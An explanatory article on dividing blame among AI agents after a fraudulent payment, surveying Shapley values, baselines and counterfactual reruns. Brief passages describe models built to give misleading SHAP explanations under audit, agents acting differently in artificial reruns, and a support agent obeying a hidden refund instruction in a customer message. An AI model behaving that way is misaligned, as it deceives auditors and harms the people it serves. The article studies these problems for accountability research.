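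The interventional version requires the fraud model's score for an invoice with a new account and an old email address, although the records contain no such invoice. This is harmless if the score equals X₁, but it may not be with a complicated model, whose output could be almost anything for cases it has learned nothing about. Kumar and colleagues describe a model whose third input is always the product of the other two. Replacing only the third input creates an impossible case, and the model's output for that case then affects the explanation of a real one.

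*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the problem to game theory, where every coalition is acceptable, and argues that explanations should leave out some sets of inputs. For agents, the counterpart of such a set is a team that never runs. *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that removing an orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to the others, can stop the whole system. Researchers often give such teams a score of zero, but Lu and colleagues object that this can confuse an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running.

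Their framework requires an investigator to specify what replaces each agent, how to weight the possible teams, and which outcome to measure. The investigator can remove an agent, or keep its role in the system and give it a different language model or a better prompt. The resulting attribution holds only for those choices.

The payment case also includes a team that would never occur if C sees only payments to accepted accounts. The coalition value for C alone assumes that both lookups refuse and C still approves the payment. This doesn't matter here, because the payment software's code rules out paying an unconfirmed account, even in a case nobody has seen. A trained model would have to extrapolate, so the objection applies again when the next agent in the chain is a language model, which might react unpredictably to a message that no real colleague would send.

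### Hiding a model's reliance on an input

A developer can exploit explanations that depend on unrealistic cases. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others on models that discriminate in real cases but behave differently in the artificial ones that SHAP uses. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that in tests on predicting income and reoffending, such models produced misleading SHAP explanations with little loss of accuracy.

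Other methods can distort an explanation without changing the model. According to *RelShap* (2026), earlier work showed that a skewed or manipulated set of background cases can substantially distort SHAP's results. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) considers a vendor who prepares the data before an audit, and shows that the vendor can lower an input's apparent importance by grouping its values differently.

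All of this has parallels among agents. C's vendor would prefer a removal baseline, under which C gets no blame. An agent might also recognise an artificial rerun and act more carefully than it did in the original run. How an investigator counts agents can also change the shares. Suppose C consists of two programs, either of which could have rejected the payment. If the investigator treats them as separate agents, a baseline of flawless conduct assigns $37,500 to each program and $7,500 to each lookup. C's vendor now bears $75,000 instead of $60,000, although nobody's conduct has changed. Fixing the list of agents and the baseline before calculating any shares leaves less room for such manoeuvres.

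### Shares that answer a different question

Kumar and colleagues also argue that Shapley values don't give people the kind of explanation they want. People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another. SHAP compares a prediction with the average prediction, which may be a value that nobody expected and that doesn't occur in any real case.

One example, from the philosopher Peter Lipton, has the same structure as the payment case. A beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. When people are asked why a beetle with both mutations has long wings, they prefer to mention the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was necessary. Dividing the result among all three factors conflicts with that preference. Similarly, someone who asks why the company lost its money instead of keeping it may want to hear only about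 C. But if three suppliers have to share the loss, someone still has to decide how much A's and B's suppliers pay, and a contrastive explanation doesn't provide those amounts.

People may also want to know what to change. Suppose a score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average score is 0. Someone with x = 1 has the highest possible score, 2, so x gets a share of 2. Any change to x would lower this person's score, even though the positive share might suggest raising x.

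Kumar and colleagues find another weakness that appears when a model multiplies its inputs. If the inputs are independent and average zero, each gets an equal share of the output, even if one is far larger than the rest. In a payment system that needed both confirmations and C's approval, a baseline of flawless conduct would likewise assign each agent $30,000, whether its mistake was subtle or glaring. An investigator therefore has to judge the seriousness of each mistake separately.

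A study of fraud analysts suggests that the choice of baseline affects people's confidence more than their accuracy. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differed only in how they treated missing inputs. The 37 participants, some of them professional analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. No version reliably improved their accuracy compared with having no explanation, but three versions, including the conditional one, raised the odds of a participant reporting higher confidence by about 50% to 60%. The participants judged cases and did not divide blame, but a table showing each agent's share of the blame in dollars could plausibly have the same effect on a manager or a court.

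### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit, which applies to any method that is complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if the shares it assigns add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. It is linear if each input gets the share it would get from its own function when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input.

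Suppose a fraud model's only input is the invoice amount, and its score is 0.1 at the baseline and 0.9 at the actual amount of $10,000. Completeness then assigns the amount the full difference of 0.8. That share is the same whether a slightly larger invoice would raise or lower the score, so a user can't infer the direction from it.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that the problem remains with many inputs. For any share and any behaviour near the actual case, there is a model that has both. This requires a class of models rich enough to include simple bent lines, as neural networks usually are, and a baseline that reaches beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the case. Any test based only on the shares then satisfies

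specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where sensitivity is the lowest probability, over the possible models, of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the lowest probability of correctly reporting that it is absent. Random guessing does equally well.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so the researchers also tested ordinary neural networks on eight standard datasets. They checked how well attribution methods could tell whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP's accuracy was close to that of random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that look only at small changes around the actual case sometimes did much better, mainly on tables of data rather than images.

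The theorem is about small changes to continuous inputs, but a similar problem arises for agents whose conduct is either right or wrong. In two example systems without a checker, agents A and B both make a mistake and the company loses $90,000.

| System | Shapley value of each agent | Saving if only A is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Either mistake is enough for the loss | $45,000 | 0 |
| The loss requires both mistakes | $45,000 | $90,000 |

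The shares are the same in both systems, but correcting A alone saves nothing in one and everything in the other. So an engineer can't use the shares to predict the effect of a repair, though a company can use them to divide a bill.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when two inputs carry nearly the same information, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and able to order every pair of inputs. Equally good models can rely on either input, so a faithful ranking must change when retraining produces a model that relies on the other one. Conditional attribution has the same limit if the two inputs have equal causal effects. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging over many trained models and reporting ties.

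This result matters less for investigating a single incident, because the set of agents that took part is already settled. It does matter if the vendor has since updated the model behind an agent, because a rerun would then test a different agent. A tie is also the sensible result for A and B in the payment case.

### What investigators can do with agents

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a specific question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. They estimate that for ten inputs, about 20,000 runs would give an over 90% chance of detecting whether a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, provided the output never changes faster than the inputs. Few companies could afford to run a team of agents so often. But someone investigating an incident usually has only a few corrections in mind, such as replacing C's approval with a rejection. In the payment case,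 the remaining step is ordinary software, so it needs only one run. If a language model made the final decision, the investigator would have to repeat each run to separate the effect of the correction from chance.

An investigator who can rerun the system must still choose which correction to test. Janzing and colleagues observe that we can meaningfully ask how far an input is responsible for an output only after specifying what the input should have been instead. There is usually no such value for a pixel in a photograph or a customer's age, but an agent acts in pursuit of an assigned goal and often has a duty that rules some actions out. C had to reject payments to the wrong account, so rejection is a principled baseline for measuring the harm its mistake caused. The investigator leaves the fraudster's invoice unchanged, as with the loan applicant's age, and changes only what C could have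 done differently.

The duty must be on record before the harm, or it becomes another way to manipulate the result. If C's vendor could claim afterwards that C only had to compare two account numbers, which matched, C's share of the blame would fall to zero.

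## What an agent's conduct is compared with

An investigator can replace C's approval with something other than rejection. Researchers who study teams of agents have used at least six kinds of replacement. They remove the agent, give it a fixed default action, let it choose again, put a different model in its role, correct its output, or assume it followed the best policy available to it.

In the payment case, what matters about C's replacement is the chance q that it would have stopped the payment. Suppose the baseline for A and B is still to refuse. If the replacement stops the payment, the Shapley value gives C $60,000 and the lookups $15,000 each, as with flawless conduct. If it doesn't, C gets nothing and the lookups get $45,000 each, as with removal. Because the Shapley value is additive, the shares for any q are weighted averages of these amounts:

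C's share = $60,000 × q

A's share = B's share = $45,000 − $30,000 × q.

| What replaces C | Chance of stopping the payment | C's share | A's and B's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 | $45,000 each |
| Another model, which catches 60% of errors | 60% | $36,000 | $27,000 each |
| A fresh draw from C, if C misses one fraud in five | 80% | $48,000 | $21,000 each |
| The best possible checker, if it catches 95% of frauds | 95% | $57,000 | $16,500 each |
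| The corrected output | 100% | $60,000 | $15,000 each |

A fixed default can put C's share at either extreme. The share is zero if the default is to approve and $60,000 if the default is to hold every payment for a human.

### Removing the agent

Removal shows what the team gained or lost by including the agent, which a company wants to know before it stops paying for one. It requires a system that still runs without the agent. The payment software does, because it pays unless C objects. A pipeline in which a planner writes instructions for a solver may not run without the planner, because the solver would have nothing to work on. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) therefore limits removal to systems that still work with an agent missing, such as a router that picks one of several agents' answers and can still pick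 from the rest.

A stopped system does no harm, so scoring it as zero can put blame on an agent merely because the system needs it to run. Suppose the payment system crashed whenever its logging agent was missing. The logging agent did nothing wrong, but no payment would go out without it, so it would be a but-for cause of the $90,000 loss. If removal were the baseline for every agent, the logging agent's Shapley value would be $60,000, the same amount C is assigned for its mistake when the baseline is flawless conduct.

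### A fixed default action

The practice of comparing an agent with a fixed default has a long history in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. If everyone in a team receives the team's reward, an agent can hardly tell what its own action contributed, because the reward also reflects what all the others did. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, from 1999, tested a reward that subtracts most of the others' influence:

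agent's reward = R(what everyone did) − R(the same, but with this agent's part set to a fixed value).

R is the team's reward. The paper called this the "Wonderful Life" reward, and such rewards later became known as difference rewards. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* (2003) uses one of the agent's possible moves, chosen in advance, as the fixed value.

The method needs a default that makes sense in every situation. "Send nothing" may work for an agent that writes emails, but a car on a road has no neutral option, because stopping obstructs the cars behind it and continuing may make it hit something. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a "move de rigueur", the action that a norm prescribes for each agent in the situation. The prescribed moves must be consistent,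 meaning that nobody collides if everyone follows them.

Their metric measures how far one agent restricts another's options. In a simulation on a grid, each agent can stay put or move up to four squares in one of four directions. Some of these moves would lead to a collision, and the rest are feasible. The responsibility of agent i for the situation of agent j is

This measure compares agent i's actual move with its prescribed move. It calculates the proportional reduction in agent j's feasible moves as (number of j's feasible moves if i makes its prescribed move − number of j's feasible moves given i's actual move) / number of j's feasible moves if i makes its prescribed move.

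The score is zero if agent i follows the norm, positive if i leaves j fewer options than the norm would, and negative if i leaves j more. George and colleagues call positive-scoring conduct assertive and negative-scoring conduct courteous. A score of 1 means that i has left j no safe move, so i is fully responsible for j's situation.

In one example, two agents are in the same lane and the one behind moves forward one square, leaving the one ahead with five feasible moves. How that move counts depends on the norm.

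| What the norm prescribes | Feasible moves under the norm | Score for moving one square |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 6 | 0.17 (assertive) |
| Move one square forward | 5 | 0 |
| Move two squares forward | 4 | −0.25 (courteous) |

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) extends the metric to continuous movement by measuring a range of safe accelerations instead of counting moves. In one example, a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and scores 0.3 because the pedestrian's safe range is 30% smaller than if the robot had held a steady course. In another, one agent meets two others head-on, and all three make way. If the norm is to hold one's course, they are courteous to each other. If the norm is for everyone to move left, the lone agent is courteous to one of the two and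 assertive towards the other.

The metric depends on a norm for every situation, and George and colleagues admit that such norms are hard to write. The metric also fails when two agents have the same effect. If two agents accelerate from opposite sides towards a third that is standing still, the third has no safe move left, but each of the other two scores zero because either one alone would have removed every safe move. Because the metric measures lost options rather than damage, it would also assign A no responsibility for C's situation, since A's confirmation left C as free as before to reject the payment.

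The consistency requirement is also useful outside traffic, because duties in other settings can fail to meet it. Suppose A may confirm any account that C will review, and C may approve any account that A has confirmed. Both agents could follow these rules and the company would still lose its money. Under a duty-compliant baseline, neither agent would then be responsible, although whoever wrote the rules is at fault.

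### A fresh draw from the same agent

Another option is to compare an output with what the agent usually does. The 2003 paper on collectives includes a reward of this kind, the "Aristocrat" utility, which compares an agent's actual action with its average action. The best-known later version is COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. It scores an action as

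Q(s, u) − Σ π(u′) × Q(s, u with this agent's action changed to u′).

Here, s is the situation, u is what all the agents did, and Q is a trained network's estimate of the team's future reward. π(u′) is the probability that the agent would have chosen action u′. The sum covers all the agent's possible actions, while the other agents' actions stay fixed. Because Q is an estimate, the calculation needs no reruns.

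A language model can write too many messages to list, so methods for such agents use samples. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method called C3, which holds the conversation fixed up to a certain point, samples alternative messages from one agent and compares how well the team then does. *Causal Agent Replay* likewise resamples a step from the same agent. Both require the same model version and settings, and enough samples to average out chance.

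Ben-Gal and Tong point out that averaging over an agent's own behavior, unlike removing the agent, is possible in every system, including pipelines that would stop without that agent. The two comparisons can disagree. In their example, a router uses agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's answer 20% of the time, and the team earns 1 for a correct answer. If both answers are correct, removal gives agent 1 no credit, because agent 2's answer would have earned the same reward. But if agent 1 normally gets such questions right 75% of the time, the team's expected reward with a fresh draw for agent 1 would be 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.8 instead of 1, so agent 1 gets credit of 0.2.

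If agent 1 were always right, a fresh draw would give it no credit. Similarly, the more often an agent errs, the less blame it gets for an error. In the payment case, C's share is $48,000 if it misses one fraud in five. If it would have approved invoices like this one nine times in ten, q is 0.1 and its share is only $6,000, while A and B take $42,000 each. A fresh draw measures how unusual an output was for the agent that produced it. An engineer looking for a random slip may want that, but a company that bought a bad checker would find the result perverse.

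### Why training can ignore the choice

People who train agents can often choose whichever baseline is convenient. Suppose the team's reward is −$90,000 if the fraudulent payment goes out and zero if it doesn't. C's difference reward then depends on C's default action.

| C's default action | Reward for approving | Reward for rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | +$90,000 |
| Reject | −$90,000 | 0 |

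Rejecting earns $90,000 more than approving in both cases, so C learns the same lesson. The 2003 paper gives the general rule that, under difference rewards, a change in an agent's action that raises its own reward also raises the team's, whatever the default. Ben-Gal and Tong prove a related result for a common training method. Subtracting any baseline that does not depend on the agent's own output changes the amount of noise in learning but not its average direction.

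Comparing C's options does not help assign blame, because C has already approved. Blame is based on the amount in the "approve" column, which is zero or $90,000 depending on the default. A baseline's success in training is therefore no evidence that it assigns blame correctly.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) give an experimental example in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, where they use the Shapley value to divide credit among one agent's successive actions rather than among several agents. During training, they compare each action with a newly sampled action from the agent's own policy. They prove that the average direction of learning is the same for every baseline policy.

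To test other baselines, they took a perfect 13-step run of a small game where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When the baseline is random moves, nearly every step gets the same credit, because the agent needed all of them to succeed. Credit gradually falls after the door opens, because a random agent is more likely to reach the goal by chance the closer it is.

They then compared the same run with a policy that can navigate but ignores walls and never uses the key or the door. The steps after the door now get almost no credit, because the navigator would have made them too. The credit goes in equal parts to picking up the key, opening the door and the steps in the first room that the navigator would have got wrong. Neither result is wrong, since the first comparison shows which steps were better than chance and the second shows which steps required more than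 navigation.

### Another model in the same role

A buyer usually wants to know whether a different product would have done better. Replacing the agent's model while keeping its role, instructions and tools tests this, and the system keeps running. If the substitute for C catches 60% of errors, C's share is $36,000.

The lookups can have substitutes too. Suppose each substitute lookup wrongly confirms the account 10% of the time, independently of the other. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, and the substitute checker misses 40% of errors. Even with all three agents replaced, the company would lose its money with probability 0.19 × 0.4 = 0.076, an expected loss of $6,840. That leaves $83,160 to divide among the agents. C's share is $39,420, and A and B have $21,870 each.

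C's share goes up although the total goes down, because substitutes that sometimes err, unlike those that always refuse, allow C's approval to do damage before A or B is returned to its actual conduct. The amounts also assume that the substitutes err independently. If both ran on the same model and always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong confirmation would be 10% instead of 19%, and $86,400 would be left to divide.

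The weakness of this baseline is that somebody has to choose the substitute. Lu and colleagues tried five substitutes in the same teams and found that the agents' ranking changed with the choice, mainly among the less important agents. The smallest substitute, a model with 3 billion parameters, produced almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it was much like removing the agent. For the same reason, C's vendor would gain from a comparison with a poor checker. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* allows an absent agent either to do nothing or to be replaced by a frozen reference model. For C, the first option could be worth zero and the second $36,000.

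### Corrected outputs and best policies

Failure attribution compares an agent's output with a corrected version, because an engineer wants to know which repair would have made the run succeed. This comparison requires someone who knows what the right output was. In *CausalFlow* (2026), a language model reads a step from a failed run, along with feedback on the failure, and proposes several small edits. The system tries each edit and reruns all the later steps. The step scores 1 if at least one edit turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise.

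Since one success is enough, a step is more likely to score 1 when more edits are tried. Suppose a step had nothing to do with the failure, but any rerun has a 10% chance of succeeding by luck. The step has a 41% chance of scoring 1 with five edits and an 88% chance with twenty. An investigator could guard against this by rerunning the original step equally often and comparing the success rates.

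Corrected outputs also rely on hindsight. If the fraudster's invoice was a perfect forgery, C may have had no way to know that it should be rejected. Comparing C with the best possible policy avoids this problem if the policy can use only the information C had. Such a policy might approve a perfect forgery, because a checker that rejected every invoice of that quality would stop the company from paying its real suppliers. In that case q is 0 and C gets no blame, whereas comparing C with the corrected output gives it $60,000 of blame.

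The best policy can be hard to find. Triantafyllou and colleagues could calculate it because their simulated worlds were small, but nobody knows the best policy for a language model that reads invoices. A practical substitute is to improve the agent's instructions and see how much better it does, though this measures only the gain from one attempt. The best policy may also go beyond an agent's duties, as with the law-abiding driver who could have avoided a crash by speeding.

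### Whether there was any harm

So far the $90,000 loss has been a given, but some definitions of harm need a baseline before there is anything to divide. In 2022, Jonathan Richens and colleagues defined harm by comparing an action with a default action. When the outcomes are certain, the definition reduces to

harm = the larger of zero and (welfare under the default action − actual welfare).

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different definition in the same year, using a default level of welfare instead of a default action. Roughly, conduct harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and other conduct would have led to a better outcome.

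Suppose C approved the payment but soon noticed the fraud and recovered $50,000, so that the company lost $40,000. If C's default action is to reject the payment, C did $40,000 of harm. If the default is to let payments through, as in a system without a checker, C did no harm and saved the company $50,000. The choice of default level also changes the result. The company was harmed if it is entitled to keep all its money, but not if the default level is what an unchecked system would have left it with, since it ended up with more than that.

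The choice of default affects compensation as well as vocabulary. A vendor could argue for the second default if it sold C as an optional extra, but not if it promised to stop fraudulent payments.

### Four replacements in the same teams

Lu and colleagues tested how much the replacement matters. They used four benchmarks covering crafting items in a game based on Minecraft (PlanCraft), office tasks (WorkBench), research questions (BrowseComp-Plus) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). Each team had four or five workers, who operated alone, shared their findings with each other, reported to an orchestrator, or both shared findings and reported. The teams were small enough to test every possible group of agents on 100 tasks per benchmark.

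The researchers removed agents, asked a language model to guess what removal would do, replaced the agents' model (GPT-5.4) with GPT-OSS-120B, or gave agents improved instructions. An agent's score was the resulting change in the team's success rate. To see how concentrated the scores were, they let pᵢ be agent i's portion of the total, ignoring signs, and calculated

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

for n agents. H is 0 if one agent has the whole total and 1 if all agents have equal portions. These are the results for PlanCraft, using Shapley values.

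| Replacement | Working alone | Sharing findings | Orchestrator | Orchestrator and sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Guessed removal | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Another model | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Improved instructions | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

In teams with an orchestrator, removing agents concentrated the scores on fewer agents than changing their models did, on all four benchmarks. The orchestrator explains much of the difference. Measured by Shapley value, removing it lowered success by 16 to 34 percentage points, while changing its model had an effect between a 4-point drop and a 3-point gain. The teams needed an orchestrator, but it hardly mattered which of the two models filled the role.

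The agent that wrote the code for LiveCodeBench shows a similar split. Removing it lowered the scores of teams without an orchestrator by more than 60 points, while improving its instructions raised them by only 2 or 3. An agent can therefore be indispensable and have little room for improvement. When the researchers improved the instructions of just one agent per team, average success was 48.0% if they chose the agent by its response to better instructions and 44.2% if they chose it by the effect of removing it.

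### Asking a language model to guess

On PlanCraft, actually removing agents and testing all the groups cost an average of $264 per team layout, while asking a language model to estimate the results from the records cost about $7. But on individual tasks, the model's estimates were wrong 30% to 52% of the time, mostly because it predicted success for reduced teams that failed.

The researchers also compared the estimated and real success rates of whole groups using R², which is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for estimates no better than always giving the average, and negative for worse ones. On PlanCraft, R² ranged from −12 to −39 across four judging models for teams with an orchestrator but no sharing, and from −1 to −8 for teams with an orchestrator and sharing. GPT-5.4 did worst in each case, even though the agents ran on it. More elaborate prompts, repeated votes and self-criticism didn't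 reliably improve the estimates.

The judges were usually better at ranking the groups than at estimating their success. But for BrowseComp-Plus workers operating alone, they got the order mostly backwards, with a correlation of about −0.75 between the estimated and real rankings. Their estimates were most accurate for LiveCodeBench workers operating alone, where any group without the coder was bound to fail. Chance explains only part of the error, because repeating the real removals on PlanCraft gave rankings that correlated at 0.76 to 0.86.

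These tests covered only guesses about removal. A language model might be better at judging what a corrected output would have changed, since that can depart less from the record. An investigator who asks a model what would have happened without C should still check at least some of its answers by running the system.

### Changing one agent or many

Leave-one-out, which changes one agent at a time, is another name for marginal contribution. Lu and colleagues found that it usually ranked agents much as the Shapley value did. The average correlation was 0.82 for removing an agent and 0.77 for improving its instructions, but only about 0.65 for changing its model. Leave-one-out used between a twelfth and a half as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) as the Shapley value.

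Agreement was weakest where agents duplicated each other. In WorkBench teams without an orchestrator, where two workers had the same role, the correlation for removal fell to between 0.10 and 0.50.

The researchers then changed the top-ranked agents one after another and averaged the team's success across these steps. The average was typically around 0.38, and the choice between leave-one-out and the Shapley value changed it by only 0.004. It ranged from 0.26 to 0.49 across different replacements and layouts on the same benchmark. That suggests the replacement matters more than the averaging rule, but the comparison is a little unfair because removing agents does more damage than improving them.

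Methods that rank agents similarly can still divide the loss differently. In the payment case, both methods rank C first, but only the Shapley value assigns any of the loss to A and B.

### A medical team

Lu and colleagues also audited MDTeamGPT, a team of agents that discusses medical cases. They replaced the model behind one agent at a time and measured the effect on diagnostic accuracy and on answers to medical ethics questions. The agents ranked in almost opposite order on the two measures. Replacing the safety reviewer's model reduced the ethics score by 8 percentage points and accuracy by 1. Replacing the specialist's model reduced accuracy slightly but raised the ethics score by 6 points.

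The researchers then replaced the models of the three agents that seemed to lower the ethics score while adding little to accuracy. The ethics score rose by 4 points, and accuracy stayed the same. Removing three agents instead lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. The samples were small (100 diagnostic questions and 200 on ethics), so one point of accuracy is a single question. But the difference between replacing and removing agents fits the other teams' results, and it matters to a hospital deciding what to do about a troublesome agent.

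These scores all measure an agent's contribution to success over many tasks, not its fault for a particular harm. A checker that stops 80 frauds in 100 would score well, and removing it would cost the company a lot of money, but it would still have wrongly approved the $90,000 payment.

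## What the other agents in the chain are assumed to do

Only ordinary software acts after C, so an investigator who replaces C's approval can work out what would have happened next. This is harder for A, because B and C still have to act. The baseline for A must therefore also specify what B and C do once A's conduct has changed. The investigator can assume either that they repeat what they did in the actual run or that they respond to the change.

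### Holding later agents fixed or letting them respond

Suppose B doesn't look anything up, but reads A's answer and copies it. As before, A confirms, B confirms, C approves, and the company loses $90,000. If an investigator imagines A refusing but keeps B's confirmation fixed, the account still has the one confirmation it needs, and the company still loses its money. If the investigator lets B respond to the change, B copies A's refusal, the account has no confirmation, and the company keeps its money, so A is a but-for cause of the loss.

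C could respond too. Suppose that if the lookups disagreed, C would notice and reject the payment 70% of the time. The average saving from correcting A then depends on which agents are assumed to respond.

| Who responds to A's refusal | Saving if the lookups work separately | Saving if B copies A |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | $90,000 |
| C only | $63,000 | $63,000 |
| B and C | $63,000 | $90,000 |

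So even in the original case, with separate lookups, A's refusal makes a difference unless C would approve the payment whatever A answered. A court that accepted the 70% figure would find that A's refusal would probably have saved the money.

The Shapley value also depends on whether B's "actual conduct" means its output (a confirmation) or its practice of copying A. If it means the output, the shares with C held to its approval and flawless conduct as the baseline remain $15,000 each for A and B and $60,000 for C. If it means the practice, B adds nothing to any group of agents, so A and C get $45,000 each and B gets nothing.

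In statistics, a direct effect is the effect of changing one agent's output while holding the others' outputs fixed, and a total effect also includes how the others respond. A company that wants to know what a correct answer from A would have saved needs the total effect. The direct effect measures what A's output added to the outputs the others produced, but it can require an impossible situation, in this case B copying a confirmation that A never gave.

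*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a similar problem in tools that replay runs. If an error also changed the outside world, editing only the agent's history removes the error from the history but leaves its effects in the world. For example, the edited log might show that A refused while the account is still on the accepted list. Measuring the total effect requires restarting the run before the error, or correcting both the history and the world.

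### Redrawing a step

*Causal Agent Replay*, a method by Jaineet Shah, has an agent choose again at one step and then reruns everything after that step. This creates a problem when agents behave partly at random. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The support agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation.

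Suppose the agent obeys such instructions 60% of the time. Redrawing the decision then lowers the chance of a refund from 100% to 60%. Redrawing the harmless lookup has the same effect, because the agent then has to make the decision again. An irrelevant early step therefore looks as important as the decision that led to the refund.

Shah's solution is the "point of commitment", the latest step where redrawing still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. Once the agent has decided on the refund, redrawing later steps doesn't change the outcome, so the decision is the point of commitment. The method also correctly identified the middle step in an artificial three-step model where that step determined the outcome.

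The point-of-commitment rule always picks one step, even when two are equally involved. In a second artificial model, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. Shah's version of the Shapley value gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45, and gave a third, irrelevant step about 0. The total was 0.909, against a correct value of 0.91, which implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Their exact shares are therefore 0.455 each. Redrawing one step at a time would give the earlier step 0.91, because the later step is also redrawn, and the later step 0.70. The rule would pick only the later step.

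*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* notes that the method has been validated only on these two artificial models. Shah's examples also use simulated tools, so no real payments or emails have to be undone before a rerun.

### Rerunning with the same luck

One way to remove the false effect of irrelevant steps is to let later agents respond to the change in the rerun while reusing their original random draws. This treats each choice as the result of what the agent read and a random draw. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, compared this approach with Shah's on an artificial chain of four steps.

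Steps 1 and 3 of the chain are irrelevant. Step 2 is a retrieval that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. Step 4 is an action, also 0 or 1, that matches the retrieval 90% of the time. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and the action. In the run that Mahale examined, both were 1, so the outcome was 1. The table gives the average change in the outcome when each step is redrawn.

| Step redrawn | Later steps redrawn too | Later steps respond with the same luck | Later steps held fixed |
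|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (irrelevant) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (retrieval) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3 (irrelevant) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (action) | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Mahale proves that in this chain, redrawing all the later steps gives step 1 the same effect as the retrieval on every run. In 60 runs, Shah's rule always picked the final action. With the same luck, the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 of them. Mahale considers both answers defensible, because the outcome became inevitable at the final action, while the retrieval made most of the difference.

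Keeping the same luck has its own flaw, because an effect of zero doesn't prove that a step was irrelevant. In about one run in ten, the action does the opposite of the retrieval, so one is 1, the other is 0, and the outcome is 0.5. Changing the retrieval with the same luck also flips the action, so the outcome stays at 0.5 and the measured effect is exactly zero, although the retrieval clearly matters.

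Reproducing the randomness in an agent's output is also difficult in practice. Mahale cites a test in which a language model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts, even with a setting meant to remove randomness.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need to reproduce the original run's random outcomes. It restarts the run at the suspect step, first with a different action and then with the original one, and compares the success rates by subtraction. The reruns with the original action are a placebo, because they include the effect of restarting and the agent's chance of recovering anyway. Applied to redrawn steps in Mahale's chain, this comparison would give the two irrelevant steps 0, the retrieval −0.45 and the action −0.05. The retrieval would get −0.45 even in runs where the action did the opposite. The result describes what usually follows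 from a step, which may differ from what would have followed on this occasion.

### Substituting a correct action

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reruns the later steps, but replaces the suspect action with a correct one. A language model receives the failed run, any error messages and the right answer to the task. Starting at the first step, it proposes a small correction that doesn't reveal the whole solution, and the system continues from there. If the run still fails, the model moves to the next step. The first step whose correction leads to success is the decisive error.

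Replacing an agent's action with a corrected one can reveal the effect of a mistake the agent makes every time, which redrawing the action misses. But as with *CausalFlow*, the search may stop at a harmless early step, before it reaches the real error, if the rerun from that step happens to succeed by luck. Placebo reruns would reduce this risk.

The researchers used these reruns, and errors they injected into successful runs, to label more than 2,000 failures and train a small model to find decisive errors. Feedback from this model improved the performance of existing multi-agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%. The labels are evidently useful for repairs, even if some identify the wrong step.

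*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds the later steps fixed. The method corrects every step up to a chosen point, keeps the original steps after it, and uses a language model to estimate the outcome. This avoids a rerun, but the later steps may include reactions to a mistake that has been corrected. If B copies A, correcting only A's step leaves B's confirmation in place, so the company still loses its money. The loss disappears only once B's step is also corrected, so this kind of test could blame B for A's mistake.

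### Effects through agents and through the environment

An investigator can also measure how much of an action's effect depends on the later agents. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, split the effect of one changed action into two parts:

total effect = change when only the later agents respond + further change when the environment responds too.

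The environment is whatever the agents act on, such as a patient's body. In the main example, an AI and a clinician treat a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI recommends treatments, and the clinician can override them. At step 10, the clinician followed a recommendation to use mechanical ventilation, and the treatment eventually failed. If the clinician had given drugs to raise blood pressure instead, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success.

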